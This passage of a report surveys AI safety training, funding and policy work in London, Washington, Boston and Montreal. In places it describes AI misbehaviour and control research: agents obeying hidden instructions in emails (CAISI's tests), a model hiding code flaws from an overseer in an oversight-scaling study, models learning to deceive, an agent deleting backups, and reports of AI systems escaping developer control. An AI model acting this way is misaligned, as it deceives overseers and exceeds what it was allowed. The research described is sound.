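| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46 percent of those from the first four rounds | 49 percent employed or interning in alignment work, 29 percent researching independently |
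| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni | Between half and four-fifths or more at AI safety organizations, depending on the round |
| MATS, August 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | 75 percent working in AI safety or security |
| GovAI, 2025 report | Fellows a year after finishing, number not given | About 60 percent in longer-term AI governance roles |

Many alumni did not reply to the 2024 survey, so the share working in alignment is uncertain. It was about 36 percent if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment, and about 90 percent if all of them did. Independent research also covers very different situations, from working on a well-funded project to living on a few months of savings.

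The 2025 analysis is also inconsistent. Its table gives higher percentages than its text, and puts most respondents at both an AI safety organization and a frontier lab. The 75 percent figure may rest on better data, since MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked. GovAI has also built a database of its alumni's careers. Its 60 percent figure leaves out people in graduate school, temporary jobs and technical AI safety, so it is stricter than MATS's.

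Both programs choose applicants who already look promising, and these figures don't measure how many of them would have found such work anyway. It would be fairer to compare MATS participants over a few years with the 63 people on its waiting list, who nearly got in.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three would help someone get a job even if the training had taught them little.

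Some people who train in London stay there and others leave for the United States, but nobody has published the proportions. The published results sort alumni by type of employer, not by city. GovAI's fellows have gone to AISI and Google DeepMind, but also to the US Senate and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. MATS's extension fellows commonly go to frontier labs, AISI or smaller research groups.

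### One funder, busy mentors and the pull of California

LISA's income depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. LISA also charges long-term residents for desks, at rates that vary with what they can pay, but these fees give it less independence than they seem to because some residents have the same funder. ARENA, for instance, received £845,790 from Coefficient Giving in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in training people in London, LISA could lose its grants and some of its paying tenants in the same year. LISA knew this was a weakness, and its advertisement for a chief executive asked for someone to widen the donor base.

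These organizations also share people. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI in Berkeley, among LISA's trustees. Jake Mendel, a former research scientist at Apollo, now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving and mentors MATS fellows from the Bay Area, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. A funder who knows the researchers can judge a small project quickly and well. But someone whose ideas don't appeal to this circle will meet the same opinions at the training program, the office and the foundation. AISI's grants and Apollo's investors have made this problem less serious than it was in 2023.

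Experienced mentors are scarcer than the summer's ratio of 100 mentors to 120 fellows suggests, because nearly all of them have other jobs. In the 2024 survey, the mentors who helped least were generally those with little time or little mentoring experience. Eighty-two percent of alumni called their peers a major part of the program's value, while 72 percent said the same of mentorship. A few mentors also do a large share of the mentoring. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has taken on about 60 MATS fellows, nearly a tenth of the 631 alumni.

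So far the expansion hasn't visibly lowered standards. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, though mentors may be comparing each fellow with the others that year. The shortage of mentors is worse in London, where MATS has had only a few. A newcomer in London who wants a particular supervisor may have to spend the summer in Berkeley, and will make friends and meet employers there.

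Organizations are also drawn to the Bay Area. Apollo Research had three people in a new San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It also planned to open a Washington office in June because of growing interest from the American government. Apollo was expanding more than leaving London, since it continued to advertise every open role in both London and San Francisco. But it sponsors visas and allows transfers between offices, so a researcher who learned the work at LISA can now move to California without changing employers.

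## Washington: think tanks, policy fellowships and federal testing

Apollo and GovAI both planned Washington offices for 2026 because the US government has powers over AI that Britain's lacks. Most frontier labs are American companies, and the Commerce Department decides which countries can buy the chips that advanced AI needs. But few congressional offices employ anyone who understands how the chips or the models work. Since 2019, donors worried about AI have tried to fill this gap by paying for think tank research and the salaries of experts in government.

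### Research for officials

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started at Georgetown University in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That was about ten times what the funder had committed to Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley three years earlier. By 2021, CSET had over 50 full-time staff, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $42 million, which brought CSET's funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI in Oxford. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, became its interim head in 2025.

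CSET often collects information that officials don't have time to gather or can't read in the original language. For a September 2025 report, it examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by China's military to see how the military was working with commercial companies. CSET (2026) says the report informed Congress's oversight of chip exports to China, and the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at a conference based partly on it. This research is useful but has little to do with losing control of AI. Open Philanthropy counted CSET's founding grant as spending on AI risk, though much of the grant paid for expertise on China and national security.

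RAND, a much older think tank, started as a research project for the Air Force and became an independent nonprofit in California in 1948. Its work on AI grew after Matheny became chief executive in 2022. In November 2025 RAND merged a center on technology and security with one on biological threats to form its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Two of the center's teams, with more than 15 researchers in total, work on AI security, according to a RAND job advertisement. Donors fund much of the center's research. RAND and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, also run Canary, a project on evaluating the risks of new models.

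RAND's clearest effect on policy was through President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that Matheny and a colleague had helped draft the order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Because Biden had issued the order without Congress, President Trump could revoke it the same way, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

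The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research organization in the EA movement, in 2023. In 2025, IAPS published eight major reports, hired ten people, and chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Its topics include AI agents, data center security, and how to keep a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor. IAPS also says it contributed to two bills about computer chips, though such claims are hard to check.

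### How chip tracking got into a bill

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy chips in a third country and ship them on. IAPS published the paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In the basic method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

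No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, so it can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key.

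Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, was co-lead sponsor in the House, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank. Cotton's version gave exporters 180 days to add location verification (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). A House amendment that August allowed a year (House Rules Committee, 2025).

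In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act that would let the Commerce Department choose from about four ways to secure the chips, including timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that "periodic" inspections would also satisfy the bill. A data center could move smuggled chips before an inspection unless inspectors came without warning. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound.

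Rehman assumed that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, had lengthened the deadlines. The association publicly opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But seven months earlier, the House amendment had already allowed a year, so only earlier or private lobbying could explain that change. Foster later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

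By July, senators were preparing to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A news item reposted in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) called this a big win for "China hawks." In mid-November Congress was still negotiating, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

IAPS says that the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification. The paper came out about a year before the bill, so this is possible, and IAPS can fairly take credit for developing the idea early and explaining it to officials, but not for the votes. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* relied on a recent smuggling case and a recommendation from the House committee on China. FDD Action argued that America was in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. These arguments would have appealed to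 Cotton and Huizenga even if IAPS had never existed. IAPS also published a report on chip smuggling with another think tank, but it appeared in June 2025, too late to have inspired the bill.

Safety researchers have another reason to want chip tracking. If governments ever agree to limit the training of dangerous models, they will need to know where the chips are. The bill could help with that, though most of its supporters back it to keep America ahead.

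### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places experts in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It selects and trains them, helps match them with an employer, and pays for one or two years of their work. A senator's office can therefore get a full-time AI specialist without using its own budget. A listing at Rutgers University gives salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

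Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's review of 2025, which says that its programs together had helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Some of those people might have made the move anyway. TechCongress, a similar program that covers technology more broadly, placed 15 people in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

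### The dispute over donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for staff in congressional offices that were working on AI rules. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics worried that a billionaire's priorities were reaching Congress through people who appeared to be ordinary staff. They also said the network was distracting from harms AI was already causing, and that strict licensing of powerful models could protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

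Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it didn't screen applicants for ideology. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organization. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. It also noted that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for government staff.

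The party split is good evidence that Horizon wasn't working for one party. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that fellows share a view of AI. A funder doesn't need to give instructions if applicants already think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and an office with one AI expert has nobody to contradict that person. But members of Congress choose which fellows they take and how they vote, and many offices would otherwise have relied on company lobbyists for technical advice. The criticism is strongest as an argument for disclosure and for more kinds of donors, and it doesn't show that fellows wrote laws against the wishes of the people they worked for.

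Horizon's income has since become more varied, at least according to tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which is based on those filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023 and is not listed for 2024. The largest grants listed for 2024 came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard's charity, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't identify those donors.

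Horizon has also worked more openly with conservatives. In 2026 it ran a Washington workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. According to an announcement shared by Harvard University (2026), many past participants went on to programs including the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

CSET's donors have also changed. Google's charity and a donor named Craig Falls top its list of 2025 gifts, with at least $1 million each. The list doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, though CSET may still have been spending their earlier grants, which ran to 2025. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. These amounts are small for a think tank of CSET's size, but a critic of donor influence is unlikely to prefer a chip company to Open Philanthropy as a sponsor of research on chip exports.

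### Lobbying and elections

American charities can do only limited lobbying, so people who want to promote particular bills often set up separate groups. One is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules and is led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The Institute for Law & AI, which grew from 20 staff to 28 in 2025, stays closer to research. That year it briefed congressional aides on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which Republicans had put in a budget bill. The institute argued that much of the proposal might break the Byrd Rule, which restricts what the Senate can include in such bills, and says its memos circulated widely. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, too wide a margin for any single group to claim credit.

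By then AI companies were building up their own policy teams in Washington. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Both spent more in 2025. A congressional aide who wants to understand a new model can now call the company that built it. That makes an independent expert in the office more valuable, and probably easier for a company to hire away.

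Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, which supports safety rules. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

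The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few races. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as a vote on AI. Still, members who take office in January have seen that they can support AI rules without losing their seats. Any law will need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

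### A small testing center with changing leaders

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that its core mission would continue. This was partly right. CAISI kept testing models, but in March its parent institute, NIST (2026), listed five focus areas that included spreading the use of American AI and tracking competition with China, and none mentioned loss of control.

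CAISI's published work reflects this mixture. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. In one test, AI agents doing ordinary tasks, such as handling email, encountered hidden instructions to do something harmful. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. This finding is useful to anyone choosing an AI agent, and it also helps American companies sell their products.

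The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which is $10 million a year according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. NIST put the budget at $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 budget year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to give CAISI a firm basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

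Besides its money problems, CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

CAISI has also become less open. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, two White House officials whom Lutnick had invited that spring to help manage CAISI. Budd cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and asked them to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). But NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so at least one result came out shortly before the letter or after it. In November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped.

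The White House's control then grew. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people hope the move will bring CAISI more money and attention. It may also help CAISI get early access to models, as it had in September when the White House briefly withheld them from Britain. But outsiders can't judge tests they never see, and the White House has a reason to withhold bad results because it wants American AI to sell well.

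### The September accord

CAISI has no power to block a model's release, and the administration has relied on promises from companies. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

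Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and in early November the Associated Press reported that his administration hadn't said how it would check on them. Part of an answer came on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord may create work for testing companies like Apollo, but the commitments remain voluntary, and a company that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

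### Starting a career in Washington

Most of the people who built the first safety organizations in Washington brought experience from elsewhere. Matheny had been at FHI, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy in San Francisco before helping to found CSET. Companies and research groups still send people to Washington to explain their work to officials.

People interested in policy, though, can now start in Washington. Horizon invited current students and recent graduates to apply for its 2027 fellowship, which offered up to two years of paid work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). IAPS and, since 2025, GovAI run fellowships with groups in Washington, and students at RAND's graduate school, which has a campus there, can work at its AI center. A newcomer can learn the subject, meet employers and find a second job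 without first living in Berkeley or London. These programs are hard to get into. Horizon's totals count the people it placed, not how many stayed after the funding ended.

Technical researchers have fewer reasons to start in Washington. CAISI is the obvious employer for someone who wants to test models for the government, but it has little money and has lost two directors in a year. A young engineer would probably learn more at a lab or nonprofit in the Bay Area, or at AISI in London if immigration and nationality rules allowed it.

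## Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts: university labs and student groups

Professors at MIT and Harvard in Cambridge, and at Northeastern University in Boston, can supervise technical doctorates in AI safety, which few professors in Washington can do. Students at MIT and Harvard run large AI safety clubs. The nonprofit Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) supports the clubs and pays newcomers to do research. But the area has few AI safety jobs for people who finish their training.

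### The research groups

David Bau at Northeastern and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark at MIT lead the best-known groups. Using mostly the groups' websites, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) roughly estimates that Bau's group had 12 people in 2025, Hadfield-Menell's 10 and Tegmark's 5. A researcher at Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley replied that the analysis counted 10 people there when it should have counted about 18.

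Bau's group works on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Bau and colleagues studied how a large open-weight model tracks what characters in a story believe. For example, if Ann fills a bottle with beer, Ben fills a cup with coffee, and neither watches the other, the model should answer that Ben doesn't know what is in the bottle.

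The researchers found that the model gives each person and each container an internal label, roughly "first" or "second", and stores copies of these labels at the word for the drink. When a question mentions Ann and the bottle, the model looks back for the drink with matching labels and retrieves the word "beer". If the story adds that Ben was watching Ann, the model creates another label linking the two and uses it to add what Ann did to what Ben knows.

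To check this explanation, the researchers copied internal values from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another. The answers changed as predicted, which is good evidence that the labels cause the answers. A system that deceives people has to keep track of what they believe, so observing that tracking might eventually help to catch deception. The stories were very simple, though, and the model may do something different in an ordinary conversation.

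Tegmark is a physicist, and some of his group's work treats safety as something to measure and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, examines how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. It measures ability with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A player's expected score against an opponent *d* points stronger is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven.

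Models of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer. In one game, a model hides a flaw in computer code. The researchers estimated how fast each side's skill grows with general ability. The two rates can differ, because a small gain in general ability may help the deceiver more than the overseer.

Some researchers hope to control very capable AI with a chain of supervisors, in which people trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding links makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. With the best number of links and a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was about 52 percent in a debate game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games. The percentages are not forecasts, because a real developer could check a system many times and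 in several ways, but they are evidence against relying on such a chain alone.

Hadfield-Menell earned his doctorate at Berkeley with Russell before moving to MIT. His Algorithmic Alignment Group works on concepts, training methods and policy, and emphasizes how people and AI systems interact. With his student Stephen Casper and others, he developed a way to train models against failures that nobody has yet found. The method disturbs a model's internal activity and trains the model to behave well anyway. Developers usually look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them, which helps only with the kinds of input they thought of. In tests on images and text, the MIT method usually made models more resistant to new attacks than the ordinary method did.

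Harvard does a lot of AI research, but less of it is specifically about safety. Its Kempner Institute, which Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's foundation endowed with $500 million, studies intelligence in brains and machines. Some of its researchers work on interpretability, but the institute as a whole is not a safety center. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, planned new work for fall 2025 on controlling AI agents and on the disputes among people who want to speed AI up, people who fear it and people who doubt it will amount to much, according to its *Open House Handout* (2025).

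Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and it held its first public event at MIT. It is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute now campaigns in Washington and Brussels, and its staff are spread over several places. Its local presence is mainly Tegmark, who also advises MIT's student club. Graduates are therefore unlikely to find a job with the institute in Boston.

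### From a reading group to research

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in spring 2022 and is now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). By March 2023 it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 more students in its reading groups, according to The Harvard Crimson. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also began in 2022.

Students normally start with a reading group. MAIA's lasts eight weeks, and during the academic year about ten people meet each week with two experienced members over a free dinner. They have no homework and need no background in AI. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists topics including how fast AI is improving, how a written goal can differ from what people meant, and how a model might learn to deceive its developers. AISST also runs technical and policy reading groups. It has had over 100 applicants for the policy group and accepted about half,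 according to AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

Students who want to continue can apply for membership, which gives them computing power, weekly research discussions and a 24-hour office. MAIA also accepts people from other universities and independent researchers if they live in the Boston area, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. Members who need stronger technical skills can take CAMBRIA, a boot camp between semesters that uses the curriculum of ARENA, the London program. It requires only Python and basic linear algebra, and aims to teach participants to reproduce published experiments.

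The universities have begun to teach AI safety themselves. For Harvard's first AI safety course, in fall 2025, 274 people filled in the interest form, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. To get in, they had to reproduce emergent misalignment, a known result in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated ways. Students ended the course with a short research paper and a poster. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists a student project on how "subliminal learning" happens, in which one model picks up a hidden trait from another's output. For instance, a model can come to favor owls after training only on lists of numbers generated by a model that favors owls.

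It's hard to say how many members the clubs have. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) claims more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people in its online chat, but MIT's club register shows 127 members. Some of the difference could be outsiders who never joined through the university, and "active" is a loose term. MAIA also counts 43 papers by members and alumni. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) reports that members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) released over 24 papers and policy works that summer, many of them from cities such as San Francisco, London and Washington. The clubs deserve some credit for this work, but it also depended on supervisors elsewhere.

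### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) started in late 2022 and is the parent organization of both clubs. When it first advertised for staff, CBAI wrote that the area could do much better on office space, advanced training, research, events, internships and jobs. It has since made progress on all of these except permanent jobs.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) had room for up to 15 people in its first research fellowship, in summer 2025. The next fellowship was the same size and ran for ten weeks from February to April 2026. It paid fellows $8,000 and provided housing and weekday meals, according to CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Each fellow spent an hour or two a week with a mentor, who might come from Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. CBAI's research managers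 helped the rest of the time. About half of the summer 2025 fellows received funding to continue for one to four months.

For summer 2026, CBAI doubled the number of places to 30 and raised the stipend to $10,000 for nine weeks, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. That is about $1,100 a week, compared with the $1,600 that MATS will pay in January. CBAI sponsors no visas (*Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*), so foreigners can take part only if they already have permission to work in the United States, as many foreign students and recent graduates of American universities do. The program therefore draws mostly on people already at American universities.

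CBAI also organizes five weekend workshops per academic year with the two clubs, held in Essex, a small town north of Boston. Each brings together about 40 participants and some ten guests from safety organizations. In spring 2026, CBAI was hiring someone to increase the number of workshops to eight, run monthly gatherings in Cambridge, and start specialized workshops with professors, according to its job listing *Workshops and Events Lead*. It planned to quadruple its staff that year.

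All this costs much more than CBAI used to spend. According to Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, CBAI spent about $1.13 million in 2023 and $1.11 million in 2024. In 2024 it took in $1.97 million and ended the year with $1.36 million in assets. Thirty stipends of $10,000 come to $300,000, and each fellow can also use up to $10,000 of computing, so a single summer could cost $600,000 before housing, food and salaries.

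Like LISA in London, CBAI and the clubs depend heavily on one donor. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records a grant of $612,470 for MAIA's office and running costs, more than half of CBAI's total spending the following year. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* names Coefficient Giving as the group's funder. Few student clubs have this much money, and MAIA would probably lose its office without it.

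### Why people leave

The clubs and CBAI don't publish figures on where their alumni live, but they name some employers. Some of CBAI's first fellows went to Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, and to Constellation and Redwood Research in Berkeley, while others started their own research group. MAIA lists the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI and the nonprofits Redwood Research, METR and the AI Futures Project, all headquartered in the Bay Area. It also lists CAISI, the federal testing center.

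Organizations mention their most impressive placements and are less likely to mention a student who stays at MIT for a doctorate, so these lists can't show what proportion of students leave the Boston area. They do suggest that people who want to work for a well-known safety employer usually have to move away.

Individual careers follow the same pattern. Xander Davies, who helped start the Harvard club, joined AISI in London. Sam Marks helped run the club while finishing a mathematics doctorate at Harvard, then worked with Bau before moving to Anthropic. Marks returned in April 2025 to speak at one of the Essex workshops. CAIAC, another student club that attended, lists six speakers. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood, and only one, Bau, came from a Boston university. The workshops are a good way for students to meet researchers, and they also help Bay Area employers recruit.

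People would leave the area even if nobody recruited them, because it has too few research places. American doctorates in computer science usually take five or six years. If all 27 people in the three groups were doctoral students, only about five places would open each year, and applicants from around the world would compete for them.

| Step | Length | Places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISST policy reading group | Eight weeks, part-time | About 50 a round |
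| Essex workshops | A weekend | About 40, five times a year |
| CBAI summer fellowship | Nine weeks | 30 |
| Doctorate with Bau, Hadfield-Menell or Tegmark | Five or six years | At most about five a year |

The shortage of supervisors is a little less severe than this suggests, because other professors in the area also supervise safety work without calling themselves safety researchers. But CBAI's fellowship can double in a year, much faster than a university can double its number of professors.

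A doctorate keeps people in one place for much longer than a fellowship, and a senior academic may stay for decades. Bau and Hadfield-Menell can also choose problems that no company would pay for, and can publish criticism of companies without asking permission. But the area lacks places for their students to go next, since it has no frontier lab headquarters and no safety nonprofit on the scale of METR or Apollo.

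Anthropic is the most likely exception. In September 2026 it leased 24,000 square feet at One Kendall Square, near MIT, with room for 120 people. About 50 of its staff were already working from a WeWork in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said it chose the location because many life scientists nearby use Claude. Neither that explanation nor Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease* mentions a safety team. Some of the 50 may do safety research, and other employees in Cambridge could ask to join a safety team remotely. For now, though, the office appears to be for selling to biologists and working with them.

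Boston also has trouble keeping the rest of its AI industry. Four MIT graduates founded the coding company Cursor in San Francisco, and the medical AI company OpenEvidence moved from Massachusetts to Miami. The Boston Globe (2026) reported in February that local executives had formed a coalition to keep such companies, offering young firms a recruiter and cheaper legal services. The investor Lily Lyman, who helps lead the effort, thinks a company that hires ten people in the area will probably stay. At the coalition's first big event, Governor Maura Healey tried to persuade OpenAI's Sam Altman to come back to the East Coast, but he declined. Safety graduates are therefore probably leaving for much the same reasons as other AI graduates, and more safety training in Boston won't change that unless somebody also starts organizations there that will hire them.

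### The missing shared office

A shared office is one way to keep people in the area who work remotely or don't have an employer yet. Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) proposed one, modeled on Constellation and LISA, in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* Covarrubias worked at Kairos, which supports university safety groups. They wanted the office to serve mainly professionals, including whole organizations that had no office. They had found a space beside Harvard with 24 rooms and 36 desks and hoped to open it by early fall 2025, but they had not signed a lease and first wanted to know whether enough people would come.

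No announcement of an opening seems to have followed, and in 2026 a reader commenting on *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* still called a Boston hub "long overdue". The essay itself, however, seems to include Boston among the cities that already have a shared office for safety work. Both can be right, depending on what counts as a hub. CBAI has a round-the-clock office in Harvard Square, which its fellows share with the student clubs, and MAIA has an office for its members. Neither office was set up for someone like a 35-year-old engineer who wants to rent a desk for a new safety organization.

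Toronto has had an office of that kind since January 2025, and more than 30 people had access to it when Trajectory Labs, the nonprofit that runs it, announced it. Boston almost certainly has enough researchers to fill 36 desks, at least if students count, but it's less clear that enough of them have salaries. A shared office could keep a graduate in Boston if METR or Redwood allows remote work, and it might produce a new organization or two, as LISA's building did with Apollo, but most people who finish CBAI's fellowship need a job first.

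## Smaller centers, from New York and Montreal to Singapore

Boston trains more safety researchers than it can employ. Most smaller cities train and employ fewer, and their centers tend to depend on a single scientist, institution or group of organizers. Montreal has the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Brussels has the office that enforces the European Union's AI law. In Singapore and Germany, organizers have tried to bring people together before there were many safety employers there.

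### Montreal

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. ChatGPT alarmed him in early 2023, and he was the lead signatory of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter that year, but the companies did not pause. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in spring 2024 he began work on what became LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI.

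LawZero developed inside Mila and still has its office there. It launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, according to *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or until roughly the end of 2026. By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year.

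LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is meant to judge what is true without having goals of its own. Ordinary chatbots learn to imitate human writing, and critics think this is partly why they flatter and sometimes deceive. LawZero builds its system on statements that are demonstrably true or false. If an AI agent tried to delete a company's backups, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. The limit is hard to choose, since a strict one would block a lot of useful work. The monitor also has to understand the plans of an agent that may be more capable than it is.

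Conjecture, the London company, has to persuade customers to replace the models they use. LawZero has an easier task, because a customer could add LawZero's monitor to the model it already uses. LawZero may still build a complete model of its own later.

Governments are now paying for LawZero to grow. In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" that amount. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and computing power in Canada.

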